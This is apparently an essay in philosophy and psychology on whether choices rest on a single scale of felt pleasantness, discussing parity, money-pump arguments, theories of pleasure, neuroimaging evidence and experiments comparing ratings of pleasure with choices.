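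She can sometimes choose rationally without settling on a weight. In a puzzle by Caspar Hare, two options are on a par and remain so when one is slightly improved. Suppose a coin decides which evening she gets. Under one plan, she gets A for heads and B for tails, with free popcorn worth 0.1 units of pleasantness either way. Under the other, she gets B for heads and A for tails, without popcorn. Whichever way the coin lands, she can't say that the first plan gives her the better evening. But its average score is 0.1 higher at every weight, and Hare thinks she should choose it. Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, develops a related rule based on every coherent way of filling the gaps in her preferences. So even a pluralist who can't weigh richness against pleasure may be able to choose between some gambles without simulating the evenings.

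In *The possibility of parity* (2002), Chang argues that two things can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, so hard cases don't have to be gaps in comparison. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She considers a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone obviously less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to the last sculptor, and Chang thinks one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable to Michelangelo too. Her argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else, so someone who explains hard cases by vagueness can question the step. But if parity exists, giving each artist an exact number can't represent it, since two numbers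 are either equal or one is larger.

### Everyday choice without a common scale

Chang also argues that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, called the *covering value*. Cheese is better than chalk as food but worse for writing on a blackboard. In her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays, Chang imagines someone choosing between a Hitchcock thriller and a concert of Bach played on wine glasses. The chooser cares about pleasure but has no idea how much she will enjoy the Bach. She may choose by novelty instead, which makes the decision easy.

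This chooser doesn't need to simulate the concert, because she knows it will be new to her whatever it sounds like. A pluralist can say that she values novelty, while a one-scale theorist can say that she is guessing she will enjoy the concert, since new things often turn out to be fun. One could distinguish these explanations by telling her beforehand exactly how much she would enjoy each evening and seeing whether novelty still influenced her choice.

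Chang distinguishes the lack of a common unit from the impossibility of comparison. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, she points out that giving money to Oxfam may be morally better than buying a car, even if no unit measures both. She also thinks that the lack of a common unit undermines expected utility theory. It does undermine a version that assumes the unit exists beforehand, as Edgeworth's did. But von Neumann and Morgenstern build their scale from preferences between lotteries, so they only need a person to be able to rank the lotteries consistently.

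She also distinguishes comparing values in general from comparing particular examples of them. Happiness and the pleasure of eating may be incomparable in general as contributions to well-being, but a once-in-a-lifetime meal might still contribute more than a brief moment of happiness in the sun. Likewise, a pluralist who can't say whether beauty matters more than comfort can still choose a magnificent concert despite a slightly hard seat.

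Walasek and Brown go much further, arguing that everyday choices in general have no common scale and that a person can compare options by only one covering value at a time. Suppose a university is choosing between two job candidates. One scores 62 on a measure of how often their work is cited and 4 out of 10 for teaching, while the other scores 40 and 7. If research and teaching are incommensurable, nobody can say whether 22 more points for research outweigh 3 fewer for teaching. The university can choose by research alone, by teaching alone, or by counting the criteria on which each candidate wins.

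Counting the features on which each option wins requires only rankings, but it can lead to inconsistent choices. Suppose the filmgoer is choosing among the comedy, the famine film and a concert of music she knows well. She ranks them comedy, concert, film for pleasantness; concert, film, comedy for beauty; and film, comedy, concert for novelty. The comedy beats the concert on two of the three features, the concert beats the film on two, and the film beats the comedy on two. Her preferences therefore violate Transitivity, and she has no best option.

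This is a familiar paradox of voting, with features in place of voters. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings into one consistent overall ranking can satisfy four conditions at once. The method must work for any set of rankings, agree with them when they are unanimous, compare two options without regard to a third, and never let one ranking decide everything. Walasek and Brown conclude that people who can use only rankings will inevitably be inconsistent sometimes, but they acknowledge that information about amounts would avoid this problem. The formula V uses amounts, so it never produces a cycle.

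Walasek and Brown support their claim with several findings. In experiments on choosing between flats with different rents and distances from the city centre, participants who could answer "cannot compare" as well as "indifferent" chose "cannot compare" almost 20 per cent of the time. How much people will pay for pain relief also depends strongly on how much money they have available, although someone who could put pain and money on one scale should find the exchange easy. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports another experiment, on choice under uncertainty, that found incomplete and intransitive preferences in the same data. Multi-utility models allow incomplete preferences but not intransitive ones, so they can't explain both.

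These findings make it hard to believe that people have a precise, stable score for every option. They are weaker evidence that people have no common scale, because someone with a rough or noisy scale would also be inconsistent and might often say she couldn't compare two flats.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron objects that some trade-offs are very easy. For example, a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would not hesitate to accept a treatment that raised her chance of a miscarriage by one in 100,000. Walasek and Brown reply that she might be following a simple rule, such as putting her own survival first. But a woman with that rule would accept the treatment however likely it was to cause a miscarriage, as long as it made her even slightly safer. If she would hesitate at some higher risk, she isn't following that rule and seems to be weighing one danger against the other.

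### Money pumps

Some philosophers think that a rational person must have complete preferences, whether or not actual people do. If they are right, the filmgoer ought to settle on a weight for richness. Their argument doesn't require that weight to be zero, so having complete preferences would not make her a one-scale chooser.

Their argument relies on a *money pump*, a series of offers that leaves someone paying for a thing she could have kept for free, even though she knew all the offers in advance. Suppose the filmgoer has a ticket for evening A. She can exchange it for B, then exchange B for A−, which is like A but with a worse seat and a pleasantness of 7.5. Since B scores anything from 7 to 9, she has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−. She might therefore accept both exchanges and end up with A−, although she could have kept A, which she definitely prefers.

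In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) acknowledges that this series of offers doesn't force her into a loss, since she could keep B at the second step. He argues that a rational person would see the danger and keep A at the start. But he constructs a longer series of offers in which this precaution isn't enough to protect her.

Thornley replies that the agent can avoid every such trap by never taking an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. After exchanging A for B, she refuses A−. Her preferences allow this because she doesn't prefer A− to B.

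Thornley also argues that the policy never makes her act against her preferences, as long as the preferences she has are transitive and she can foresee her later choices. Suppose she turns down A and goes on to choose between B and C. Because she foresees this choice, she turns down A only if at least one of B and C is not worse than A. The policy could conflict with her preferences only if it ruled out B as worse than A while she preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and she would not have turned down A.

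Gustafsson rejects policies like this because he assumes that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. On his view, the evening she has already given up, A, shouldn't affect her choice between B and A−. The assumption is attractive because people often do badly by clinging to past decisions. But if her preferences don't decide between B and A−, she loses nothing by letting her history decide, and she protects herself from a definite loss. Andersson and Hsieh report that Broome takes a similar view of careers. He thinks choosing law over music also means choosing law over any worse career in music. Someone who later takes the worse musical career is not irrational if she disowns her earlier decision, but she is in a puzzling position if she endorses both.

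Thornley's reply makes it doubtful that incomplete preferences are irrational. It also weakens the case for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume Completeness. For Continuity, he offers only what he calls "almost" a money-pump argument. So he has not shown that the woman who refuses to risk her novel for a glass of lemonade is vulnerable to a full money pump, even if her preferences are complete.

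## Whether pleasant experiences share one measurable quality

Besides consistent preferences, the one-scale view requires that a warm bath, a good joke and an elegant proof all contain some amount of the same quantity, felt utility. Many philosophers doubt that these pleasures have such a quantity in common.

### The heterogeneity problem

Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, quotes Fred Feldman's comparison of the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing on a quiet beach with the cool, invigorating pleasure of a cold beer on a hot day. Feldman thinks they don't feel at all alike. In *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, he writes that "there simply is no such feeling" as the "pleasure itself" that some philosophers have believed in. Barlassina, in *Valence*, retells a joke whose point is that smelling flowers doesn't give the same pleasure as an orgasm.

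Philosophers call this the *heterogeneity problem*. It threatens the one-scale view because a scale has to measure something. If a bath and a proof share no felt quality, then 6 units of pleasantness from each have only the number in common. Rem Edwards, whom Moen also quotes, thinks the word "pleasure" covers many different feelings that people like and want to prolong. At best, those feelings would have a family resemblance, in which each is like some of the others but no single feature is common to all.

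People compare pleasures all the time. Moen points out that eating bread is less pleasurable than eating cookies, and that eating bread can go from pleasant (the first four slices) through neutral (the fifth and sixth) to painful (anything past the seventh). Such comparisons make a common scale plausible but don't prove that one exists, because someone who ranks a bath above a joke may be reporting which she prefers rather than which contains more of some feeling.

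### A feeling of pleasure itself

The simplest solution is that every pleasant experience comes with a second, separate experience, the pleasure itself. Moen finds this theory in Bentham and compares it to a thermometer, which measures the effects of sunbeams, boiling water and ice cubes on a single scale. The theory would suit the one-scale view well, because a person could report the amount of pleasure without knowing or caring what had produced it.

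However, an experience doesn't seem to divide into a sensation and a separate feeling of pleasure or pain. Stuart Rachels notes that when someone jams a finger, she feels the pain in the finger itself, not a neutral sensation there plus a general drop in how she feels. William Alston argues that a separate feeling of pleasure would distract people from whatever they were enjoying, whereas people tend to pay more attention to things they enjoy. If pleasure and pain were levels of one overall feeling, a person also couldn't feel both at once, but Moen finds that he feels mild pleasure and mild pain together when he eats chocolate while pinching his finger.

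Bramble's *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being* presents a subtler version, which he first defended in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*. He thinks that there is a feeling of pleasure itself, but that it is spread through an experience in tiny amounts, most almost imperceptible on their own. Sunbathing and drinking beer would both be full of these small feelings, arranged in different patterns, which would explain why Feldman can't find a likeness. Bramble also cites Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that people make gross mistakes about their own current experience, even when they reflect on it carefully.

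Bramble's theory allows for a single scale, on which an experience is more pleasant the more of the feeling it contains. In principle, an instrument could measure only that amount. But if Feldman can examine his pleasures for years and miss what they share, the five people who rated durian may have misjudged theirs too. Bramble's reply to the heterogeneity problem therefore casts doubt on the ratings a chooser would rely on. He also describes a variant with many feelings of pleasure instead of one, which would produce several quantities with no obvious way to add them.

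### Tone, colour and loudness

Other philosophers think that pleasures feel alike without sharing an ingredient. Crisp compares them to colours. Red isn't bluish, but red and blue have something in common that no sound has. The comparison explains how pleasures could be alike, but it doesn't provide a scale, since red is neither more nor less of a colour than blue. Crisp has to add that enjoyment comes in degrees, as he assumes when he says that a novel was more enjoyable than a lemonade.

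Smuts says pleasant experiences are simply those that feel good, and admits this is not illuminating. He thinks nobody can cleanly separate this good feeling from the rest of the experience. The abstract of a talk at the 2026 AAP philosophy conference argues that the heterogeneity problem seems serious mainly because people expect to be able to isolate whatever makes an experience pleasant, as if it were a sensation. That fairly describes Feldman's argument. But Moen objects that Smuts gives doubters no reason to believe all pleasures belong on one scale, beyond telling them to look again.

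Moen's own theory, *dimensionalism*, starts from Shelly Kagan's comparison of pleasantness to the volume of a sound. A symphony, falling rain and a bird's song are very different, but any of them can be louder than another. Loudness is a dimension along which sounds vary, not a kind of sound or an extra sound that accompanies the rain. Moen holds that experiences vary in a similar way along a dimension with pleasure on one side and pain on the other. This view avoids the problems with the thermometer. The pain is in the finger because the sensation there is itself unpleasant, and the taste of the chocolate can be pleasant at the same time because it is a different sensation.

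If Moen is right, there is one scale, because things that vary along a dimension have more or less of it. Whether someone could read off the pleasantness alone is more complicated. Jacobson (2023), in *On the Very Idea of Valenced Perception*, compares valence to the brightness of a colour. A very dark red and a very dark blue can look different and have no separate patch of darkness in common, yet be equally dark. Similarly, a headache and a cracked elbow can feel equally bad without feeling bad in the same way. So nobody can feel the pleasantness of durian without its taste, but the one-scale view requires only that a person who has felt both can report how pleasant it was and leave out the taste.

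Jacobson also points out that the same taste can be pleasant at one time and unpleasant at another. She used to detest aubergines and now loves them, though they seem to her to taste the same. Someone who knew exactly how aubergines taste, but not how much she would like that taste, would lack the number she needed. Jacobson suggests, however, that liking a taste also affects the taste itself, so the two may not be fully separate in experience. With smell, an outsider can learn something about pleasantness without smelling anything. In research that Jacobson cites, the axis that best explained how odour molecules differ in structure correlated with how pleasant people found them.

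Dimensionalism is the best answer to the heterogeneity problem, because it accepts that pleasures feel very different and still allows them to share a common quantity. Its weakness is that Moen supports it mainly by showing that it avoids its rivals' problems. Pleasantness might be two or three dimensions that people treat as one, and Jacobson calls a single continuum from negative to positive an empirical conjecture. The comparison with sound also supports only half of the one-scale view. It shows how different experiences could share a quantity, as sounds share loudness, but sounds also vary in pitch and rhythm, and these affect which sounds people choose to hear.

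### When pleasure depends on wanting

Attitude theorists think pleasant experiences share an attitude the person takes toward them, rather than a feeling. On Chris Heathwood's theory, an experience is a pleasure if the person having it wants it at that moment for its own sake. Feldman instead explains pleasure by the attitude of enjoying or taking pleasure in something. The warmth of the sand and the chill of the beer can then both be pleasant without feeling alike, because what makes them pleasant is how the person responds to them. These theories can also explain why children usually dislike coffee and adults often love it, even if it tastes the same to both.

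The attitudes come in different strengths, so they could form a single scale. But the scale may include too much. Suppose the filmgoer wants the experience with a strength of 6 while watching the famine film, and 4 of those units are due to its beauty. On Heathwood's theory, the film's pleasantness is 6. A pluralist would say that its pleasantness is 2 and that she also values its beauty. Heathwood and the pluralist would no longer disagree about what she will choose, because everything she values in the experience would already count as pleasure on Heathwood's theory. Friends' ratings would then be no easier for her to use than on the pluralist view. Van der Deijl resists this wide use of "pleasure".

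Felt utility would then be close to preference utility. Moen goes further and says that attitude theories make hedonism identical to the view that people are well off when they get what they want. That exaggerates, because Heathwood counts only wants about the experience a person is having, and not, for example, a wish that one's grandchildren prosper after one's death. Wants during an experience can also differ from the preferences that led to it. The man with the toasters was indifferent between them at breakfast, but he didn't want the shock. So on Heathwood's theory the one-scale view could still be false if people knowingly chose experiences that they would want less while having them, but not because they chose beauty over pleasure.

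An attitude theorist could avoid this by counting only the wants that are based on how good the experience feels. But then feeling good would have to be something other than being wanted, and the heterogeneity problem would return.

The theory itself also faces objections. People seem to want pancakes because pancakes are pleasant. If being pleasant just means being wanted, that explanation means only that they want pancakes because they want them. Bramble adds that some pleasures go unnoticed. A patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks had never given smell a thought, but after losing it found the whole world "radically poorer". It is hard to see how the patient could have wanted particular smells without being aware of them. Heathwood and Feldman have each replied, but Bramble (2019), in *Unknown pleasures*, argues that neither reply works. The pancake objection is more convincing than the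 one about smell, because the patient may have noticed the smells at the time and paid them little attention.

### Looking for pleasantness in the brain

If introspection can't settle whether pleasures have something in common, brain scans might help. Crisp and Kringelbach (2017), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, contrast two possibilities. On the *bolt-on view*, an experience becomes pleasant when one or more brain circuits common to all pleasures become active alongside it. On the *dissimilarity view*, no circuit is common to all pleasures, so the pleasantness of music might have a different basis in the brain from the pleasantness of lemonade.

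Crisp and Kringelbach conclude that current evidence favours the bolt-on view, and so counts against Mill's division between higher and lower pleasures. They rely mainly on imaging research in which food, sex, drugs, friends, music and art produced strikingly similar activity in overlapping regions. They also argue that evolution tends to reuse old circuits, and that a common currency would make it easier to choose between pleasures. They accept that combining thought with a pleasure circuit might produce a new kind of experience, and say that for now this is largely a matter for introspection. When they introspect, they find the pleasure of lemonade much the same as that of music.

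The arguments from evolution and efficiency, like Sripada's "How else?" argument, give reasons to expect a shared circuit without showing that one exists. The overlap is more direct evidence, but two pleasures can activate the same region in different patterns. Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues therefore examined the patterns in *Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals* (2014). They scanned 16 people who viewed 128 pictures, rated how positive and how negative each one made them feel, and then tasted sweet, sour, salty and bitter liquids. Average activity in the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex rose for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures, but the fine-grained patterns distinguished the two. The more similar two pictures made someone feel, the more similar the patterns were, and this also held between pictures and tastes.

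Chikazoe and colleagues then tried to identify each person's feelings from patterns of activity in the other participants' brains. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. Their method was right 55.6 per cent of the time for pictures, 54.2 per cent when they used responses to pictures to identify feelings about tastes, and 54.6 per cent in the other direction. By comparison, they could tell which picture someone was looking at with 80.1 per cent accuracy, using a region that processes objects. The results for feelings are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are far too weak to predict whether a particular person will like a particular food.

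Later studies point the same way. *Identifying Core Affect in Individuals from fMRI Responses* (2016) reports that researchers could identify the valence of people's responses to audiovisual clips, even when they had trained their method on other people's brains. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, compared pleasure directly with pain. They dripped liquid chocolate or capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, into the mouths of 58 people, who rated how they felt from moment to moment. A model of valence that used seven brain regions predicted these ratings with an average correlation of 0.11, and it did about as well (0.10) on another 62 people. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in the ratings. A separate model of how strong the feeling was, whether good or bad,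 did better, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.16, and it relied on largely different spots within the same regions. (Brain signals for what sounds and pictures are worth to people also come in shared and sense-specific forms, according to *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* (2024), but worth may differ from pleasantness.)

Barlassina reports Carruthers's point that paracetamol changes how unpleasant both physical and social pain feel, as one would expect if the two shared a mechanism. This evidence concerns only unpleasant experiences.

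These findings make it more likely that pleasures have something in common besides the name. They don't show whether Bramble, Moen or Heathwood is right, since a shared pattern could belong to a feeling, a dimension or an attitude. The participants looked at pictures, watched clips and tasted things, so the studies provide little evidence about the pleasure of following a proof. The researchers found their patterns by matching brain activity to people's ratings. If someone rates a photograph highly partly because she admires its composition, the matching pattern may reflect her admiration as well as her pleasure.

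### Mixed feelings

Mixed feelings suggest that pleasure and suffering need separate scales, and the ratings that Chikazoe and colleagues collected seem to support this. The average correlation between ratings of positive and negative feeling was −0.53, whereas one might expect −1 if negative feeling were just the reverse of positive feeling.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose someone rates her positive and negative feelings about three pictures on separate scales from 1 to 7, and none gives her mixed feelings. The pleasant picture gets 7 for positive and 1 for negative, the neutral one gets 1 and 1, and the unpleasant one gets 1 and 7. The correlation between her two ratings is −0.5, even though all three pictures fit on a single line from bad to good. The neutral picture weakens the correlation because it scores low on both scales. Evidence of mixed feelings would have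 to come from pictures that score high on both.

Brain research on smell gives some support to the idea that pleasantness and unpleasantness lie on separate axes. *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors* (2026) cites studies of flies, rodents and humans in which olfactory areas responded differently to pleasant and unpleasant odours, although people experience pleasantness as continuous. Chikazoe and colleagues found a continuous scale of pleasantness in the orbitofrontal cortex. Both findings could be true if the brain processes good and bad smells separately at first and combines the results later.

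If pleasure and suffering lie on two axes, a single scale requires an exchange rate between them. Suppose the famine film gives the filmgoer 8 units of pleasure and 3 of suffering, while the comedy gives her 4 of pleasure and no suffering. If a unit of suffering cancels one unit of pleasure, the famine film scores 5 and beats the comedy, but if it cancels two, the famine film scores 2 and loses. Moen's dimension puts pleasure and pain on opposite sides of zero, but that alone doesn't determine how much pleasure makes up for a given pain.

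The rate might depend only on how the feelings feel, in which case there is still one quantity. But it might also depend on how much a person minds suffering. Two women could then feel exactly the same during both films and choose differently, because one is more willing to suffer for pleasure. Each would care only about valence, but no single quantity of it would explain both choices.

### Whether the numbers can be added

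Even on a single axis, ratings may not support the arithmetic people do with them. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, as when someone knows that one crowd was bigger than another but not by how much. On a *linear* scale, equal steps stand for equal differences, so the step from 2 to 3 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 6 to 7. The Richter scale for earthquakes gives more than an order but isn't linear in the energy released, since its step from 6 to 7 is a million times as large as its step from 2 to 3.

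Wodak (2018), in *What If Well-Being Measurements Are Non-Linear?*, argues that nobody is justified in assuming that ratings of well-being, or of pleasure and pain, are linear. Researchers rarely test this assumption, although they need it whenever they add or average ratings. People may only be ranking their experiences, or they may be using something like the logarithmic Richter scale, as untrained listeners tend to do when rating loudness. The loudest sound a person can tolerate has about ten million times the pressure of the softest she can hear, so a linear scale would need unmanageably large numbers. The range from a barely noticeable pain to agony may also be vast. Wodak suspects that people assume ratings are linear because researchers write them as ordinary numbers, which would lead people to assume this whether or not it was true.

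This matters to the person at breakfast in Thailand. She ordered the pineapple, at 5, because her likely 8 and possible −4 for durian averaged only 4.4. Now suppose that each extra point stands for a doubling of the feeling, so that a rating of 1 means 2 units of pleasure, 2 means 4 units and 3 means 8, with negative ratings working the same way for displeasure. The pineapple is then worth 32 units. The durian is worth

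0.7 × 256 − 0.3 × 16 = 179.2 − 4.8 = 174.4,

so she should order the durian. The ratings haven't changed, but the advice is reversed.

She can make some choices without knowing how the points are spaced. If everyone who had tried durian rated it above 5, and she had good reason to think she would too, she could order it. She can also choose between two experiences whose ratings she knows for certain by picking the one rated higher. She needs the spacing when she has to weigh a likely pleasure against a possible displeasure, or add up an evening minute by minute as Edgeworth proposed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method provides spacing, but for preference utility, and the result also reflects her attitude to risk.

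Wodak's argument leaves open that feelings have definite sizes which ratings fail to capture. In that case, better measurement could make the sums meaningful. But if pleasantness has only an order, no instrument could do so, and felt utility wouldn't be the kind of quantity Edgeworth wanted to integrate. Researchers can check loudness ratings against sound pressure, but brain scans don't yet provide a similar check on pleasantness. Lee and colleagues converted their participants' ratings into ranks, which discards the original spacing, and their model of valence predicted the ranks about as well as it predicted the original ratings.

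## Whether choices follow pleasantness

Even if pleasantness forms a single scale, people might not choose by it. The physiologist Michel Cabanac spent several decades comparing people's choices with separate ratings of pleasantness.

### Trading cold, fatigue and pain

Cabanac (1991) proposes in *Pleasure* that people settle conflicts between motives by adding up pleasures and displeasures, so they will accept something unpleasant if it comes with something pleasant enough to outweigh it.

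Cabanac had people in swimsuits walk on a treadmill at 3 km an hour in a climate chamber, varying the air temperature from 5 to 25°C and the treadmill's slope from level to 24 per cent. For each of 25 combinations, the walkers rated the temperature and the exercise separately, and Cabanac added the two ratings to make a map of pleasantness. In other sessions, he fixed either the slope or the temperature and let the walkers adjust the other. They chose cold air on a steep slope and lukewarm air on the level. After an hour, their settings fell in the pleasant areas of the map.

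In a second treadmill experiment, people had to climb 300 metres. Cabanac fixed either the speed or the slope and let them adjust the other. Their choices followed lines of equal discomfort, calculated by adding separate ratings for the chest and the legs. But the choices also followed lines of equal climbing time, so the walkers were working at a roughly constant power. Cabanac concludes that pleasure guides people towards what suits their bodies. But physical strain may have determined both the ratings and the choices, without the rated discomfort causing the choices.

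That explanation is less convincing for his experiment with a video game. Twelve people each took part in three sessions. In the first, they played the game for an hour and rated their pleasure every five minutes. In the second, they rated how pleasant the temperature felt as the room cooled from 25 to 7°C. In the third, they played while the room cooled, and could leave whenever they liked. If people add up pleasures, each player should have left when the displeasure she had reported at the cold equalled the pleasure she had reported in the game. The correlation between predicted and actual leaving times was 0.977. Heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature did not predict when people left.

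This is impressive support for the one-scale view, because the ratings came from separate sessions and predicted how long each person would stay. But people stayed about five minutes longer than predicted. Cabanac thinks they needed the time to make up their minds, since at the predicted moment they had no more reason to leave than to stay. However, they would also have stayed after the cold began to outweigh the pleasure if the game offered something besides pleasure, such as the chance to find out what came next. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

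Cabanac (1986), in *Money versus pain*, paid ten men to hold a sitting position against a wall without a seat. The rates ranged from 0.2 to about 7.8 francs per 20 seconds, each two and a half times the one below it. The pain began after about 15 seconds and grew steadily. Each step up in pay added roughly the same amount of time. If going from 0.2 to 0.5 francs kept a man in position for ten more seconds, going from 0.5 to 1.25 would add about ten more.

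People can evidently trade pain against money in an orderly way. But the men in the study rated only the pain, and Cabanac assumed that each man stopped when the pain outweighed his pleasure at the thought of the money. A pluralist could accept the same results and say that the men wanted the money for many reasons.

### Pleasure at the thought of a decision

Cabanac later extended his theory to decisions with no obvious connection to bodily comfort. In *Pleasure in decision-making situations*, Cabanac, Guillaume and colleagues (2002) gave 12 people 50 everyday situations with four possible responses to each. Someone who finds a wallet in the street, for example, could leave it there, hand it in, hand it in without the cash, or keep it. The participants rated how pleasant or unpleasant it was to read about each response, then said what they would do. They picked their highest-rated response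 much more often than the 25 per cent expected by chance, and their lowest-rated response less than 2 per cent of the time.

People might have enjoyed reading about the right thing to do. To check this, the researchers had them identify the most ethical response in 20 of the situations. On average, they had chosen a clearly unethical response in about four of these, and 64 per cent of those choices were the ones they had found most pleasant to read about. So approval of the ethical option doesn't fully explain the match between choice and pleasantness.

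Another 12 people rated the pleasure of reading short mathematics problems, each followed by a right or wrong answer. They later took a multiple-choice test on the same problems. They tended to choose the answers they had rated most pleasant, even when those were wrong. But they were trying to choose correctly, so the most likely explanation is that an answer pleased them because it looked right. A person's view of what to do with the wallet could affect her pleasure in the same way. Cabanac and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that pleasure causes the choice.

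In *Decision making*, Cabanac and Bonniot-Cabanac (2007) had 60 people rate their pleasure at reading five policies on each of ten political topics, such as immigration and North Korea, and then choose one policy per topic. Each choice scored from 5 points for the most pleasant policy down to 1 for the least pleasant, so totals could run from 10 to 50, with 30 expected by chance. The average was 41.4. People who had to hurry averaged 42.8, and those who took their time averaged 40.0. In a second experiment with 60 people, those told to choose rationally averaged 41.0, and the rest averaged 43.2.

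Reviewers of earlier studies had objected that the method is circular, because people will choose what they have just said they like. Cabanac and Bonniot-Cabanac reply that nobody scored 50, so the result was not automatic. That shows that choices can differ from ratings, but it also means that something besides the rated pleasure affected the choices. People seem to have weighed other considerations when they reflected, since their choices moved further from their most pleasant options when they had more time. If carelessness were the cause, more time should have brought their choices closer to those options.

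These studies also measure pleasure at the thought of an option, like the filmgoer's on her sofa in the discussion of Carruthers, whereas the one-scale view concerns the pleasantness of the experience itself. Someone who enjoys reading about a policy on North Korea doesn't expect the policy to give her a pleasant experience, and her pleasure may reflect the policy's justice. The treadmill and the video game are better tests because people rated the experiences themselves.

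### Happier and chosen

Most large decisions involve jobs, homes and families, which people can't try out in a laboratory. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) therefore asked 2,699 people to predict their happiness. The sample included 1,066 people in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 in a national telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. One scenario compared a job that pays $80,000 and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night with one that pays $140,000 and allows six. Most respondents said both which job would make them happier and which they would choose.

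Across all the scenarios, people's choices matched their predictions of what would make them happier 83 per cent of the time. The disagreements were systematic. In Denver, 12 per cent of people thought they would be happier with more sleep but chose the money, and only 1 per cent did the reverse. Among the students, the figures were 23 and 1 per cent. Simple mistakes should have been more evenly split. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people favoured that option more in their choices than in their predictions of happiness. When students chose between following their interests and a more practical career, 35 per cent thought their interests would make them happier but chose the career.

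The researchers included a choice between an apple and an orange as a check, because little besides enjoyment should matter there. Only 5 per cent of the answers about choice disagreed with those about happiness, and in no particular direction. The researchers also worried that asking someone both questions might encourage different answers. When they asked some people only about happiness and others only about choice, the average gap was still 7.4 percentage points, down from 10.8.

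Some students said that two options would make no difference to their happiness, including 22 per cent of those choosing between money and time. If predicted happiness were all that mattered, these students should have split about evenly between the options, but their choices were distributed much like everyone else's. This comes close to testing reducibility, which means checking whether a choice changes when felt utility is equal. But "no difference" on a seven-point scale could hide a small difference, and the students were thinking about happiness in general rather than how pleasant each moment would be.

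Benjamin and colleagues also had the students compare the options on 11 other aspects of life. Predicted happiness alone accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in how strongly the students favoured an option, the other aspects alone for 21 per cent, and all 12 together for 41 per cent. A one-point difference in predicted happiness went with a 0.46-point difference in choice when the other aspects were held fixed. The figure was 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the family's happiness, and 0.06 for social status.

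Most of these considerations are not part of how the chooser's experience feels. A woman may turn down the job that would make her happiest because it would make her children miserable, and someone who thinks a single scale captures experience can accept that reason. A sense of purpose is a better example for the pluralist because people can feel it, but the students may have been thinking about whether their lives would actually have a purpose.

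The result for "non-boringness", the aspect closest to novelty, favours the one-scale view. Non-boringness helped to predict choices when the researchers left happiness out of the calculation, with a figure of 0.07. When they included happiness, the figure fell to −0.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One would expect this if students avoided boredom because they thought it would make them less happy. But the choices were about careers, money and social life, and novelty might matter more in a choice between two films.

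Some of the gaps between choices and predicted happiness may come from feelings about the choice itself. When students could choose between a concert and a birthday, 15 per cent of those who predicted a difference in happiness expected to be happier at the concert but chose the birthday. They may have predicted how much they would enjoy the concert and forgotten how guilty they would feel about going. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* gives the example of Norma, who would prefer someone else to give her all of a sum of money, but divides it equally when she has to choose because she would feel responsible for an unequal division. The paper proposes treating options as bundles of mental states, such as Norma's feeling of responsibility. Reports of well-being would help describe the bundles, and choices would show which ones people prefer. This method does not settle whether pleasantness is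 the only mental state that matters to them.

### Satisfaction and other goals

The more closely a survey question is about feeling, the worse it tends to predict choice. In Denver, people's choices conflicted with their predictions 11 per cent of the time when they predicted which option would make them more satisfied with life, and 17 per cent of the time when they predicted which would make them feel happier in a typical week.

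In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues also found a similar pattern in a real decision. They surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training posts. The students also ranked the posts by how they expected their lives to go there, and described features such as prestige. The researchers worked out how much of one feature a student would give up for another, once from the choices and once from the predictions. The two sets of trade-offs differed substantially, though predictions of life satisfaction came closer to the choices than predictions of felt happiness did.

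Kahneman came to a similar conclusion about what people want. Mitrouchev quotes a 2018 interview in which Kahneman says that people "don't want to be happy", meaning happy from moment to moment, but want to be satisfied with their lives. Satisfaction includes a judgement about one's life, so someone can be satisfied with a difficult career that rarely feels pleasant. Mitrouchev thinks there is not yet enough evidence that felt utility differs from the utility inferred from choices. The surveys can't settle that, because they measure the happiness people predict, and nobody followed up with the respondents to find out how their choices felt.

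*Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014) had about 4,600 Americans choose between bundles of aspects of well-being. Family, health, security, values and freedom mattered a lot in their choices, along with happiness and life satisfaction. *Would You Choose to Be Happy?* (Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos, 2017) asked people in Britain and the United States to trade happiness against income, health, family, career success and education. On average, they preferred happiness to everything except health. Both studies show that people care about more than happiness, but health and freedom are not themselves felt features of experience.

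### The experience machine

Studies of Robert Nozick's experience machine have the same limitation. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. He thought most people would refuse to plug in, and concluded that they care about more than their experiences.

In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already living in a machine that simulated their experiences, and could either stay or go back to their real lives. 87 per cent chose to stay when their real life was that of a prisoner in a maximum-security prison, but only half did when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. So some people who refuse to enter such a machine may just be reluctant to leave the life they know.

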